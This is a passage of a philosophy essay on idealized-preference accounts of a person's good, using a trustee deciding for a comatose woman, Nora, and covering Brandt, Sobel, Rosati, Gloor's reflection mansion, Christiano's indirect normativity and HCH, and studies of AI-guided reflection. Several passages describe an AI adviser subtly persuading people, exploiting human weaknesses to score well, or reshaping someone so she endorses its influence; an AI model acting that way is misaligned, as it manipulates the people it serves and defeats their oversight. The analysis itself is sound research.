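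The way the information reaches the person matters too. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky considers a man who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. An AI could take its model of how the man decides, replace his beliefs with its own, and run the model again. The result would be a choice of water. The man himself learns nothing, so he is spared any side effects of learning. Brandt's patient has to live through the exposure, which might also leave him tired, numb or obsessed. Replacing beliefs works only if the AI can separate them from values, and Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a human being would be very messy.

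### What a vivid presentation adds

Brandt writes as if there were one way to represent a set of facts vividly. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which may move the same person differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what Denny would want after vividly representing the facts.

Denny could read how many lives are at stake, look at photographs of the children, or spend an evening imagining one mother's week, and all of these could be accurate. The photographs would probably move him more than the number, though partly because of how appealing the children look. He could also vividly imagine the piano, with his daughter practising in the next room and thirty years of music after dinner. Imagining both sides equally vividly seems fair, but that could mean spending an hour on each option or an hour on each person affected, which would give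 very different results.

There is evidence that the medium matters. Ji and colleagues reviewed decades of work that followed Peter Lang's 1977 article on imagery in therapy, and found that mental imagery has a powerful effect on both negative and positive emotions, as shown by people's reports and by neurophysiological measures. But this evidence concerns emotion, and an image can upset someone without changing what they want a week later. We therefore can't infer from these findings how far a person's settled values would vary with the presentation.

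One response is to show Denny every accurate representation. He would no longer depend on one helper's choice of representation, but the helper would still choose how long he spent on each. Another is to admit one idealized Denny for each representation and act only where they all agree. That protects him from a slanted presentation, but each additional Denny may also veto the donation or the piano. The choice of representation hardly matters in simple cases, since no accurate representation of bleach would make a thirsty man want to drink it.

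### Living the lives one has to compare

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. On this approach, a person's informed preferences determine how good her possible lives would be for her. To have those preferences, she would need to know what each life is like.

Sobel holds that the idealized person cannot evaluate some lives from reports alone, because only someone who has experienced them can evaluate them. A childless woman could read every study of parenthood without knowing what it would be like for her. Sobel adds that living the lives one after another may not solve the problem, because experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has spent forty years travelling the world cannot then find out what it is like never to have left her village, because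 knowing nothing else is part of that life.

This leads to the *amnesia model*. The idealized person lives one life, loses all memory of it, lives the next, and so on through them all. She then recovers her memories and compares the lives. Sobel thinks this is the most plausible way to give her the experience she needs, but he finds two problems with it. The first is that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it. After recovering her memories of the travelling life, the woman might see her contentment in the village as mere ignorance, although it did not feel that way at the time.

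The other problem is that the process might drive her insane. A defender could require that she stay sane, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser reply that perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go insane, which would leave nobody to consult.

Sobel has two more objections, and neither depends on amnesia. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so an informed Nora of thirty and an informed Nora of sixty may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and weighing them against each other raises the problem Sen faced with different people's welfare. Second, an informed person who has known far better lives may decide that the actual person would be better off dead. She might be judging by the contrast, as people might misjudge their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage.

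This last objection matters in practice under the unanimity rule. Suppose Nora will die without an operation, so her death is the default. If even one informed Nora in the admissible set thinks death is better than such a limited life, the surgeon is not allowed to operate.

Yudkowsky suggests in his comment that this judgment comes from the way people weigh losses, typically two to two and a half times as heavily as equal gains. Experimenters can use this habit to produce circular preferences, so he thinks any procedure that makes a person's values consistent would have to remove it. The informed Nora would then no longer see the actual Nora's condition as a huge loss. This may well work, but it changes how Nora evaluates things as well as what she knows. Another commenter argues that the informed person should advise raising the actual one to her own level, but a surgeon may not have that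 option.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern rejects a premise he thinks the whole argument rests on, that the judge of lives must never err. He argues that this demand would rule out far too much, because any agent following any moral system may err in some situation. If we allow errors, the judge can work with incomplete information, and an amnesiac judge can sometimes contradict herself. Gwern also describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who thinks factual knowledge is enough to assess a life and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense.

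Denny's case counts against Tupa if we think picturing the lives shows Denny something he had missed, but someone who thinks it only affects his feelings can agree with Tupa. Yudkowsky gives a reason not to trust experience too far. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he does not want that enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him heroin. A person who has lived a life knows more about it than an outsider, but living it may also have damaged her judgment of it.

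### An adviser with too many perspectives

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls the fully informed self the "Ideal Advisor" and argues against giving it authority over a person's good. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, distinguishes two kinds of objection.

Rosati first argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. In one example, a woman freely tells her friends their faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her idealized adviser has to empathize with them. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

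Loeb sees the appeal of linking a person's good to her motivations, because without the link it is puzzling why she should take an interest in her own good. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the link, finds that none succeeds, and rejects it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps the link but counts a person's ideals among her motivations. His reply would work for a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder, but not for one who is happy as she is. Even if Sarch is right that something can be good for a woman who could never care about it, a helper who gave it to her would be acting for her good but not obviously on her behalf.

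Rosati also doubts that the fully informed adviser is a coherent idea. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating either doesn't give a person new tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder to imagine, because the choice determines which sensibilities the person will develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

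Norlin thinks this does not prove that such an adviser is impossible. Beaulieu, in Gwern's summary, argues that enough memory would let someone appreciate different viewpoints. Even if either is right, the trustee still has a problem. An adviser who chooses between the lives on the basis of Nora's original character is not judging from a neutral standpoint, but if she has left that character behind, it is hard to see why her choice should count as Nora's. Row 5 of the table may therefore be closer to row 6 than it looks, because Nora may lose some of her present attachments as she becomes vividly acquainted with every life the money could affect.

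Loeb adds the practical doubts that learning enough might take many lifetimes and that a person's judgment of what is good may keep changing as new information arrives. Gwern answers that these are limits of human beings, and that human psychology is only one of many kinds that physics allows. But replacing Nora's psychology with another kind makes Rosati's worry worse. Sobel (1994) similarly says that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

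### Asking the idealized person to know less

Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options. They might not apply to an account that requires only everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy says much the same about more modest conditions, and notes that Brandt requires only established facts, while Railton requires full information. It is difficult to decide how far to weaken the requirement.

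The natural limit is to give the idealized person only relevant information. Brandt counts a fact as relevant if having it in mind would change what the person wants, but this test admits too much. A vivid film of a slaughterhouse might put a man off beef, and an equally vivid film of his own intestines might put him off salad. Both films would pass the test, but only the first seems to give him a reason to change his diet.

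Sobel's 2009 paper offers a better test. He thinks the purpose of giving someone information and experience is to show her more accurately what an option would be like. He compares this to finding out which ice cream a person likes best. Because everyone agrees that the test is about taste, the testers can decide to clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry and vary the order without knowing which flavour will win.

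Sobel's test excludes the film of the intestines, since it shows the man nothing about what eating salad is like for him. It also excludes the slaughterhouse, which shows him nothing about what eating beef is like. This is no objection to Sobel's account, which concerns a person's own well-being. But the test can't settle the case of Nora, who is in a coma and may never experience any of the results of her gift. The trustee would have to extend it to what each option is like for other people, and decide how many of them to include. If she includes only the family, she has largely decided against famine relief.

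It is also unclear who should judge relevance. Nora cannot easily do it, because she doesn't know what she is missing. An informed Nora could, but she would need all the facts before she could set some aside, which brings back the problems of full information. If the trustee judges, her own view of what matters can shape the result while appearing to be only a choice of facts. The trustee might instead choose topics based on Nora's known concerns and then supply accurate facts about them. That is more neutral, but if Nora had never thought about famine, she would learn nothing about it.

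The adviser model may limit what the idealized person can ask for, though she must still know just as much. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a fully informed self cannot want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. The actual person must have a rational way to acquire the desire, so the adviser can recommend only what she could reliably explain. This partly answers Rosati, because the actual person could follow the advice. It also resembles Yudkowsky's advice to extrapolate other people only a short distance. But the trustee can pay for Nora's schooling without first giving her a desire for it, so the limit may not apply in that case.

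crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe a parliament rather than one person who knows everything. Its members are versions of the same person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No member needs amnesia or a complete view. The two think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. But they admit that no member could compare her life with all the others, and that if most possible lives drove the person mad, random selection might produce "a vote by the mad".

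They defend such imperfections by separating two tasks. A philosopher who defines a person's good needs a plausible answer in every case, whereas a helper needs only reasonable accuracy about what the person values. This seems right, and it removes much of the force of the amnesia objections. They regain some of it under the unanimity rule, because a badly informed Nora then has a veto instead of the one vote among many she would have in a parliament. A trustee who combines partial information with unanimity therefore has to be more careful about which versions of Nora she admits.

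### Knowledge that damages the knower

Some true information would destroy an attachment that the helper is trying to serve. Suppose Nora learns that her nephew has been stealing from her for years, and she stops loving him. Her love depended partly on a false belief about him, so it seems fair to let the change count. Suppose instead that she learns, word for word, every unkind thought he has ever had about her. Most loving relatives have such thoughts, so the list tells her little about him in particular, but her affection might not survive it. Or suppose she gets to know thousands of other children so well that he no longer stands out to her, even though she was never wrong about him.

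Brandt's procedure would discard the attachment in all these cases if it faded under exposure to the facts. The trustee could instead ask whether the actual Nora would accept, in advance, that a fact of this kind was a reason to care less. She would probably accept this about the theft but not about the list of unkind thoughts. The trustee could also treat the idealized Nora as an adviser. Even if she had stopped loving her nephew, she might still want the actual Nora to go on loving him, though she might also no longer see the point of it.

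Yudkowsky's treatment of heroin suggests a third approach. He wants his idealized self to know that addiction would give him an overwhelming desire for the drug, but not to acquire that desire. Similarly, the trustee could imagine a Nora who knows that certain information would end her love for her nephew, but who still loves him when she decides what to do about him. Yudkowsky admits that this leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to build an idealized self that cares about its possible future selves without simply adopting their desires.

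A rule that protects Nora's love from information that would end it would also protect a bigot's hatred. He might know that meeting his neighbours would end his hatred of them, and prefer not to meet them. A helper could try to tell the cases apart by asking whether the feeling rests on false beliefs, but some love certainly does, and some hatred may not. She could also ask whether the person is glad to have the feeling, as Lewis would, but the bigot may be proud of his. So it is hard to exclude damaging knowledge without judging which attachments deserve protection.

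### Choices that remain open

Brandt's test of relevance counts too much information as relevant, and the amnesia model requires more of the idealized person than a helper needs. For each choice below, both options are defensible.

| Choice | Does it change verdicts or only details? |
|---|---|
| Correct the person's factual mistakes, or also teach them about matters they have never considered | Verdicts, when the new matter competes with their present concerns, as famine relief does for Nora. Neither answer changes Fred's box. |
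| Use the knowledge of the day, or everything the helper knows | Usually details. Verdicts when the helper knows of a serious harm or benefit that nobody else does. |
| State the facts, or have the person imagine them vividly | Verdicts, when the benefits go to strangers, as in Denny's case. |
| Use one accurate presentation, or several | Mostly details, but possibly verdicts when the options are close. |
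| Let the informed person acquire new tastes, or only learn about them | Verdicts, when the tastes take years to develop. Details when the person would enjoy the thing at once. |
| Follow what the informed person wants for themselves, or what they advise | Verdicts, when their needs differ, as with the film times. Probably only details for Nora's savings. |
| Rely on one person who compares all the lives, or on several with partial knowledge | Verdicts under the unanimity rule, because each partly informed person has a veto. |
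| Let damaging knowledge do its damage, or only tell the person that it would | Verdicts, whenever an option depends on the attachment at risk, as the nephew's schooling does. |

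## How the idealized person reflects: abilities, company and time

After deciding what the idealized Nora knows, the trustee still has to decide how Nora thinks about it. Two versions of Nora with the same information could disagree about famine relief if one reflected for a weekend in a noisy house and the other reflected for fifty years somewhere quiet, with a better memory and a patient tutor.

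The trustee therefore has to choose how much mental ability to add, whether Nora may alter her own mind, who keeps her company, what helpers she has, which everyday pressures to remove, and when she must stop reflecting. Yudkowsky's phrases "thought faster" and "grown up farther together" relate to several of these choices but don't settle them.

### A lakeside mansion with an AI adviser

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor divides a reflection procedure into the reflection environment and the reflection strategy, which is how the person uses what the environment offers.

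His favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion on a lake, with a superintelligent AI that answers questions and tries not to push any values of its own. The person can run experiments in virtual reality on copies of themselves. One copy might grow up in a poorer family and another might feel new emotions, and each then writes a report for the original. If an insight is too hard to put into words, the original can let a copy make the final decision. Eventually someone has to give the AI a precise statement of values, and those become the person's idealized values.

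This environment leaves nearly everything to the person. Gloor also imagines the opposite, in which an AI asks a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and assigns the person a type, as a personality quiz does. Its designers could ensure that nobody ended up a fanatic, but Gloor would not want to go through it because he would have too little understanding of the result and too little control over it.

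Strategies differ in how soon a person forms *convictions*, which are opinions they protect from drifting. Someone with a *conservative* strategy protects some opinions from the start, while someone with an *open-minded* strategy first tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view. A conservative Nora might arrive at the mansion already committed to putting family first and spend her time there working out what her family needs. An open-minded Nora would also investigate whether family should come first.

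Gloor thinks that neither strategy is better in general and that the extremes are unwise for almost everyone. Nora gains nothing from the mansion if she is completely conservative, but she has to commit to something before she can state her values, so she never leaves if she is completely open-minded.

Gloor gives two reasons to doubt that open-mindedness is the safe choice. Nora has to make many decisions just to set up her reflection, and if she is competent to make those, she may also be competent to form some moral convictions. She has also had much more practice with ordinary moral questions than with designing experiments on copies of herself, so her intuitions about helping a relative are probably more reliable than her intuitions about how to run the mansion.

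A commenter under the post asks how it can be safe to form convictions while we are still so confused about subjects like consciousness, and doubts that a conviction could last, since a persuasive argument might always overturn it. Gloor replies that convictions, as he understands them, are much weaker than hard-coded beliefs. That makes them less dangerous, but they also protect Nora less against a persuasive adviser.

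### Choices with no neutral setting

Gloor distinguishes *pitfalls*, which are failures that a good enough design could in theory avoid, from *judgement calls*, which are choices that can influence the outcome whichever way someone makes them.

Whether Nora should reflect alone or with others is a judgement call. Years alone in the mansion could make her lonely and bored, which might affect what she ends up valuing. Other people would relieve the loneliness, but she might start trying to impress them, or become more sympathetic to the values of those she loves. Someone would also have to choose her company, as with Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together. Her nephew and a doctor who treats famine victims might both be good for her, but they would probably influence her in different directions.

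The mansion also removes urgency, because the outside world is paused while Nora reflects. Gloor quotes Nate Soares, who thinks that caring enough to try to change the world takes a kind of desperation, which comes from seeing more terrible problems than one could ever work on. Gloor suspects that reflection without this pressure would feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a novel. Someone who would have devoted themselves to present injustices outside the mansion might instead become devoted to making a future utopia go well. Nora might find the paused famine an interesting problem, but if she saw the news every evening, she might think of little else. It is hard to say in which situation she would judge better, because urgency can help people notice what matters but can also stop them from thinking.

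Competition raises a similar question. Wei Dai, whom Gloor cites, observes that human deliberation is closely tied to competing for resources and showing off qualities such as intelligence and loyalty. Without an audience to impress, Nora might think more honestly. But Gloor suggests that competition may also protect people from adopting values they could not live by in ordinary circumstances. Without it, Nora might reason her way to an extreme ideal of self-sacrifice she could never have kept up at home.

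Added mental ability is harder to assess in advance. A Nora with a better memory could follow longer arguments, and new emotions might show her something she had missed. Gloor thinks she should ask before each change whether she would still trust the person she would become. Refusing every change would leave her with her present limits, but once she accepts one, a changed Nora answers the question next time, and a series of small steps that she approved could take her far from where she started.

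Even a helper with no agenda has to choose between accurate wordings, such as "your family's home" and "a property worth £300,000". Gloor also considers the order in which ideas are presented a judgement call, since Nora may find it harder to give up a principle she accepted early.

Gloor's mansion offers a partial remedy, because Nora can send one copy of herself to reflect alone and another to reflect among friends, then compare their reports. She would at least learn how much company affects her conclusions. But she would still have to decide which copy to believe, and being alone or with others could affect that decision too.

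### Pitfalls, and who recognises them

Some pitfalls on Gloor's list are plain accidents. The strangeness of the mansion and the enormous number of options might cause a breakdown, or lead Nora to lock in some values on impulse just to be done with it. Copies of her might refuse to take part in the experiments. Outsiders might simulate her reflection to find ways of influencing its result, and nobody would want to count the values that came out of such an attack.

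Addiction is another pitfall. Nora might ask for a simulation to learn how pleasure compares with pain, and then spend centuries in pleasure simulations, forgetting why she came. Gloor also imagines a piece of candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values for more of it. They might feel as if a moral argument had convinced them, though it would seem to an observer that something had gone wrong.

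Calling such cases pitfalls requires a way to tell them apart from discoveries. Suppose Nora hears a kind of music that is new to her, and afterwards wants to spend her life on it. Like the candy eater, she has had an overwhelming experience and reorganised her values around it, but many people would say that she had found something worth loving. A designer who wants to exclude the candy and allow the music has to make a judgement call about which experiences reveal value.

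Persuasion appears on both of Gloor's lists for a similar reason. He counts the adviser's choice of wording as a judgement call. His pitfalls include arguments that exploit quirks of the human mind and subtle pressure from an AI that wrongly thinks it knows the person's values better than she does. Many ordinary cases fall between these, such as a moving speech in which every sentence is true.

The distinction between pitfalls and judgement calls still helps the trustee draw the boundary. She has a reason to exclude a procedure's verdict if the procedure goes wrong through a clear pitfall, such as an attack. But when two procedures differ only in a judgement call, she has no such reason to prefer either one. Under the unanimity rule she would probably have to admit both, so each judgement call can multiply the number of idealized Noras with a veto.

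Gloor admits that one could set the pitfalls aside because they are avoidable in theory, but he is unsure about doing so, since the people who reflect will be fallible. The question matters more for a helper who must predict what Nora would conclude, because the helper has to decide whether to predict the conclusions of the Nora who would really emerge from the mansion or of one who made no mistakes there.

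### Confident but different conclusions

Suppose Nora goes through the procedure twice, once with her sister for company and once with an old college friend. Both times she starts from the same values and learns the same facts, and no pitfall spoils either run. She ends the first run certain that family comes first and the second equally certain that it does not.

On Gloor's account, Nora's values are then *under-defined*. A person's values are under-defined if even complete knowledge of their beliefs and psychology would not single out one set of values as theirs. This can also happen when someone finishes reflecting and is still undecided. The case where Nora ends up confident is harder to detect, because a helper who saw only one run of her reflection would find her well informed and free of doubt. Her confidence would not show that she had uncovered what she valued all along.

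Predicting both runs perfectly would not help, because nothing about Nora determines which companion she should have. The argument requires the change of procedure to be small, because a large change, such as brainwashing, would unsurprisingly produce a different Nora. But people can dispute how small the change must be. Nobody has run such a procedure, so we can only conjecture how under-defined human values are.

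Gloor does not think under-defined values are always a problem. The two runs might leave Nora with different theories of welfare but the same view about her nephew's schooling, in which case the trustee can pay for it. Gloor also sees nothing wrong with knowingly accepting an under-defined result. Such a result is a problem if the person would have reflected differently had they expected it. For example, someone might avoid forming convictions only because they believe reflection will lead them to a single moral truth. If they stopped believing that, they might want to settle some questions for themselves.

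Gloor compares this to discovering that "athletic fitness" could mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. An athlete who learns this can still choose marathons and train hard for them, without thinking that sprinters have made a mistake. Gloor agrees with Carlsmith that people must at some point actively create themselves, because they can't simply wait to find out who they would become.

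This advice suits someone deciding about her own life. But Nora is in a coma and cannot commit herself to anything, so if the trustee picks the run that favours family, the trustee creates that priority for her. The trustee can avoid this by acting only where the runs agree, but then does nothing for Nora when they disagree.

### Two exact constructions

Descriptions like "a mansion" and "a wise adviser" are too vague for anyone to calculate what Nora would conclude. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed two procedures that are more exact.

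#### A simulated person with a vast computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave an exact form to an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which is to specify a process for working out what to value instead of writing the values down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible world w a number:

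U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

To make this exact, Christiano uses a mathematical stand-in for the person, the simplest model that fits a record of how a real person responds to various inputs. The definition then places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with vast amounts of time and computing power to think and run experiments. The simulated person then outputs a utility function, which becomes the AI's goal.

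The AI has to reason about what the simulation would output without running it, since that would take far too long. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a fact about a sum without adding up every term. It is unclear whether an AI could do this well for the simulation. The model also has to remain accurate for a person who has spent perhaps thousands of years with an enormous computer, although the record contains no example of this.

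Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. But he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

#### A person who consults copies of themselves

The other construction is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nora receives a question and can ask a machine questions of her own. The machine gives the answer that Nora would give if she were asked the same question and had such a machine to consult. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

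This helps only if the questions get easier as they are passed from copy to copy. If every Nora passes on the same question, nobody ever answers it. Nora can instead split "What should happen to my savings?" into smaller questions, give each to a copy, and combine the answers. A copy whose question is simple enough answers it directly.

If each copy has one day and may ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels, it contains about 1.1 billion Noras, who together think for about three million years. Because no copy thinks for longer than a day, none has time to become lonely or bored, but none can spend years learning to love a kind of music or getting to know a stranger's child either.

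Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, which reproduces Christiano's description, calls this the best precisely specified model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "a pretty problematic model". Since nobody can create the copies, the text describes versions that people might be able to build. In one, an algorithm predicts what Nora would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. In another, an algorithm looks for the answers that Nora would score highest with the algorithm's help. The second version could bring back the persuasive helper, because an answer may score well by exploiting Nora's weaknesses.

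#### What the designs settle and what they hide

| Choice | Christiano's 2012 formalization | HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Added ability | A vast computer, but at first an ordinary mind | None for any one copy, only a very large number of copies |
| Self-modification | The simulated person decides | None, since every copy starts as the original |
| Company | Nobody at first, though the person may simulate others | Copies of the same person, through questions and answers |
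| Helpers | Whatever the person can program | The other copies |
| Pressures removed | The outside world | Long isolation; what else the copies face is unspecified |
| Stopping | When the person outputs a utility function | When each copy's time runs out or its question needs no further splitting |

Christiano's formalization specifies the environment but leaves the strategy to the simulated person, who must decide whether to simulate company, build an adviser or enlarge their own mind. Nora faced the same judgement calls in the mansion. They are easy to overlook because the definition has only one output, which is the result of someone choosing one person and one record. A record made on Tuesday would give as exact a definition as one made on Monday but might lead to different values, so the procedure's precision doesn't show that the person's values are well defined.

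HCH settles more, because its design rules out self-modification and outside company, so nobody can point out a blind spot that all the Noras share. The main choice left implicit is how to divide up a question. If Nora asks her copies what her family needs and what she has promised them, she is likely to hear reasons for restoring the house. If she asks how many lives the money could save, she is likely to hear reasons for famine relief. Each copy may answer its own question perfectly without seeing what the top Nora failed to ask. Gloor mentions that an overseer's manual might guide the copies, but then the manual's author makes the choice.

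Nora also has to decide how guarded to be. If she accepts only answers she can check, she is less likely to be led astray but can solve fewer problems. Arbital describes this tension and leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both safety and capability. Separately, if the chain of questions never ends, more than one set of answers can fit the definition of HCH. One such set might consist of a message so persuasive that every Nora who reads it passes it on as her own answer.

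### When to stop

A moral realist can say fairly clearly, at least in principle, that a person should stop reflecting once they know enough to recognise the right answer. A subjectivist needs some other rule. The person could choose the moment, as in the mansion, but a tired or frightened person may choose badly. The designer could fix a length of time, though any number of years looks arbitrary. Waiting until the person's conclusions stop changing seems better, but that rule would also accept the candy eater's conclusions, which have stopped changing too.

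It would be natural to ask whether the person endorses the result, but that depends on when one asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, show this in a formal model of how an AI changes someone's preferences over time. A *trajectory*, τ, records everything that happens between the person and the AI from time 0 to time T, including what the person believes and prefers at each step. The person's preferences at the end are θ_T. Kanwal and Tran write D(τ; θ_T) for the person's dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory, judged by those final preferences. It is high if the person would by then have preferred some readily available alternative. The AI's policy is acceptable only if

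D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

They call this kind of endorsement "horizon-relative". Suppose Nora could really talk to an AI adviser for years, and that the threshold ε is 3. After one year she is pleased with how her values have changed, and her dissatisfaction is 1. After five years she regrets having drifted away from her family, and it is 6. After twenty years she has accepted the change, and it is 2. The adviser passes if the horizon T is one year or twenty, but fails if it is five. The choice of T affects both which events Nora judges and which version of her judges them.

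Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement throughout a period, or add up regret with a discount for time. If the period runs from the first year to the twentieth, the fifth year now counts against the adviser. But someone must still choose when the period starts and ends, or what the discount rate is.

A stricter option is to count the person's preferences at every moment. Kanwal and Tran describe a criterion of this kind from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences. They expect it to recommend doing nothing in many real situations. The criterion resembles the unanimity rule, but applies to Nora at different times instead of to different idealizations of her.

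Asking the final Nora raises a further problem, because the adviser has helped to shape her. An adviser that turned her into someone easily pleased would pass the test. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit the AI's influence. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences they expect the person to have with the AI and those they expect under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. The sum of these distances must stay within a budget.

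This limit also depends on how long the reflection lasts. If the adviser shifts Nora's preferences by 0.1 and the shift lasts, it uses up 0.1 of the budget at every later step. A budget of 10 is gone after 100 steps, although her preferences moved only once. Over a long enough reflection, a fixed budget would rule out any lasting change, even one she had good reasons to make. Designers could let the budget grow with time, but would have to decide how fast. Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the baseline and the distance measure unspecified, and say that each involves normative commitments.

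### Sixteen minutes of guided reflection

Researchers cannot put anyone in Gloor's mansion, but they can study people who reflect briefly with the help of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether talking with one helps people explain what they value.

Thirty people from the University of Waterloo each took part in one of two studies. In the first, 21 participants watched a simulated character collect apples among other characters' orchards and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in a series of dilemmas. The participants commented on a few examples, and the language model GPT-3.5 suggested which features they seemed to care about and which others they might consider. The participants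 responded and could revise their views. This process took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios.

Blair and colleagues used the conversations to predict each participant's labels for scenarios the system had not seen. They compared the results with those of a similar system that used participants' comments on examples but not the reflective exchange. Accuracy was 68% with reflection and 59% without it in the first study, and 65% and 53% in the second. The improvement in the first study is fairly solid for a sample of this size, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 percentage points. The improvement in the second is much less certain, with an interval of 4 to 27 points.

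The improvement may have come about because the conversation helped participants express values they already had, or because it gave them new ones. In interviews, several participants in the first study said the system's suggestions had made them revise their idea of respect, while others kept their original view. Since everyone labelled the scenarios after the conversation, a model that had persuaded people to care about a feature would also have predicted their labels better. Blair and colleagues found an improvement even among participants with fixed opinions, which suggests that better communication explains at least part of it. To separate the two effects, they would have needed labels from before the conversation as well, or from similar people who never had one.

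The study also reports no follow-up, so we don't know whether participants would have given the same labels a week later. They were all aged 18 to 39 and came from one university.

The difference in length matters even more for idealization. A year of reflection at eight hours a day would last about 11,000 times as long as the average conversation in the first study. Over that time, small shifts might cancel out, level off or add up to a very different person, and a single short session cannot show which. The participants also had no time to become lonely, lose their sense of urgency or outgrow their friends.

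## The order of reflection and path dependence

In rows 3 and 4 of the table, Nora hears argument P (for distant strangers) and argument Q (for family) in opposite orders, and she endorses famine relief only when she hears P first. Those scores were invented, so the trustee still needs to know how order could make such a difference, whether it does in real people, and what she can do about it.

Reflection is *order-independent* for a person if the same material, taken in any sequence, gives the same final values. Write v for her starting values and P(v) for her values after she hears argument P. For two arguments, order independence requires

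Q(P(v)) = P(Q(v)).

If every pair of items can swap places like this, whatever her values are at the time, she can take the whole collection in any order, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can produce any order.

Some ways of changing one's mind lead to the same result whatever order the considerations come in. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. If someone starts at even odds, and one piece of evidence triples the odds and the next halves them, they end at 3 to 2. They would end at the same odds if the halving came first.

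The definition concerns the order in which Nora learns things, which can differ from the order in which they happened. If her nephew stole from her and then apologised, she has good reason to react differently than if he apologised and then stole. But if she learns of the theft and the later apology from two letters, it shouldn't matter which letter she opens first.

The trustee also needs only something weaker than order independence, because the unanimity rule uses only the sign of each score. The Noras in rows 3 and 4 differ in their scores for all three options, but those scores have opposite signs only for famine relief.

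### A toy model

We can represent Nora's leaning with a number that starts at 0 and is positive when she favours distant strangers and negative when she favours her family. Argument P adds 2 and argument Q subtracts 2, but an argument against a leaning of strength 2 or more has only half its usual effect. This seems realistic, since people with a settled view tend to look harder for faults in objections to it.

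If Nora hears P first, she moves to +2. Q then has half its effect, so she ends at +1. If she hears Q first, she moves to −2 and then back to −1. The two arguments are equally strong, but the order in which she hears them determines which side she ends up on.

Longer reflection widens the gap between the two Noras if each goes through the arguments again in the same order. In every round, the argument a Nora already favours has its full effect and the opposing one has half. In the second round, the Nora who hears P first goes from +1 to +3 and back to +2, and she ends the third round at +3. The other Nora ends those rounds at −2 and −3. After n rounds they stand at +n and −n.

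That result depends partly on repeating the same order. If the first Nora hears P, Q, Q, P, she ends at +1 rather than +2, and a Nora who hears Q, P, P, Q ends at −1. Reversing the order in the second round stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it.

Whether the division lasts also depends on how well early leanings survive, even if the rule for weighing arguments stays the same. Suppose Nora hears one round a day and half of her leaning fades each night. The Nora who hears P first ends the first day at +1, the second at +1.5 and the third at +1.75, and she never gets past +2. The gap between the two Noras levels off at about 4. If both then stop hearing arguments, their leanings fade towards 0 and the gap disappears.

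With more arguments, the balance between the sides starts to matter. Suppose there are ten, each as strong as P or Q, and Nora hears each once.

| Arguments for strangers | Arguments for family | Share of orders that end on the family's side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 7 | 3 | none |

If there are six arguments for strangers and four for family, hearing the four family arguments first takes Nora to −8. The other six then have half their effect and bring her back only to −2. With seven for strangers and three for family, no order can leave her favouring family. Each argument for strangers moves her up by at least 1, and each argument for family moves her down by at most 2, so she ends at +1 or higher. In this model, an option with more than twice as many arguments for it as against it wins in every order.

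### Reflective equilibrium

The toy model treats stubbornness as a fixed habit. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor suggests a more reasonable source. A person's attachment to her moral principles might grow each time she reconciles her views with everything she has learned so far. Accepting a new argument after that would mean revising a whole system of beliefs, whereas accepting the same argument a month earlier would have meant revising only a few loosely connected opinions.

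This harmony is called *reflective equilibrium*, and many moral philosophers treat the search for it as the main method of their subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgements as the moral views a person actually holds, whether about one case or about cases in general, and principles as candidate descriptions of her outlook that always cover more than one case. In Brun, Betz and Beisbart's account of the method in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), a person tries to systematize her initial views with a few principles, finds that they don't quite fit, and adjusts the views and principles to each other until they do.

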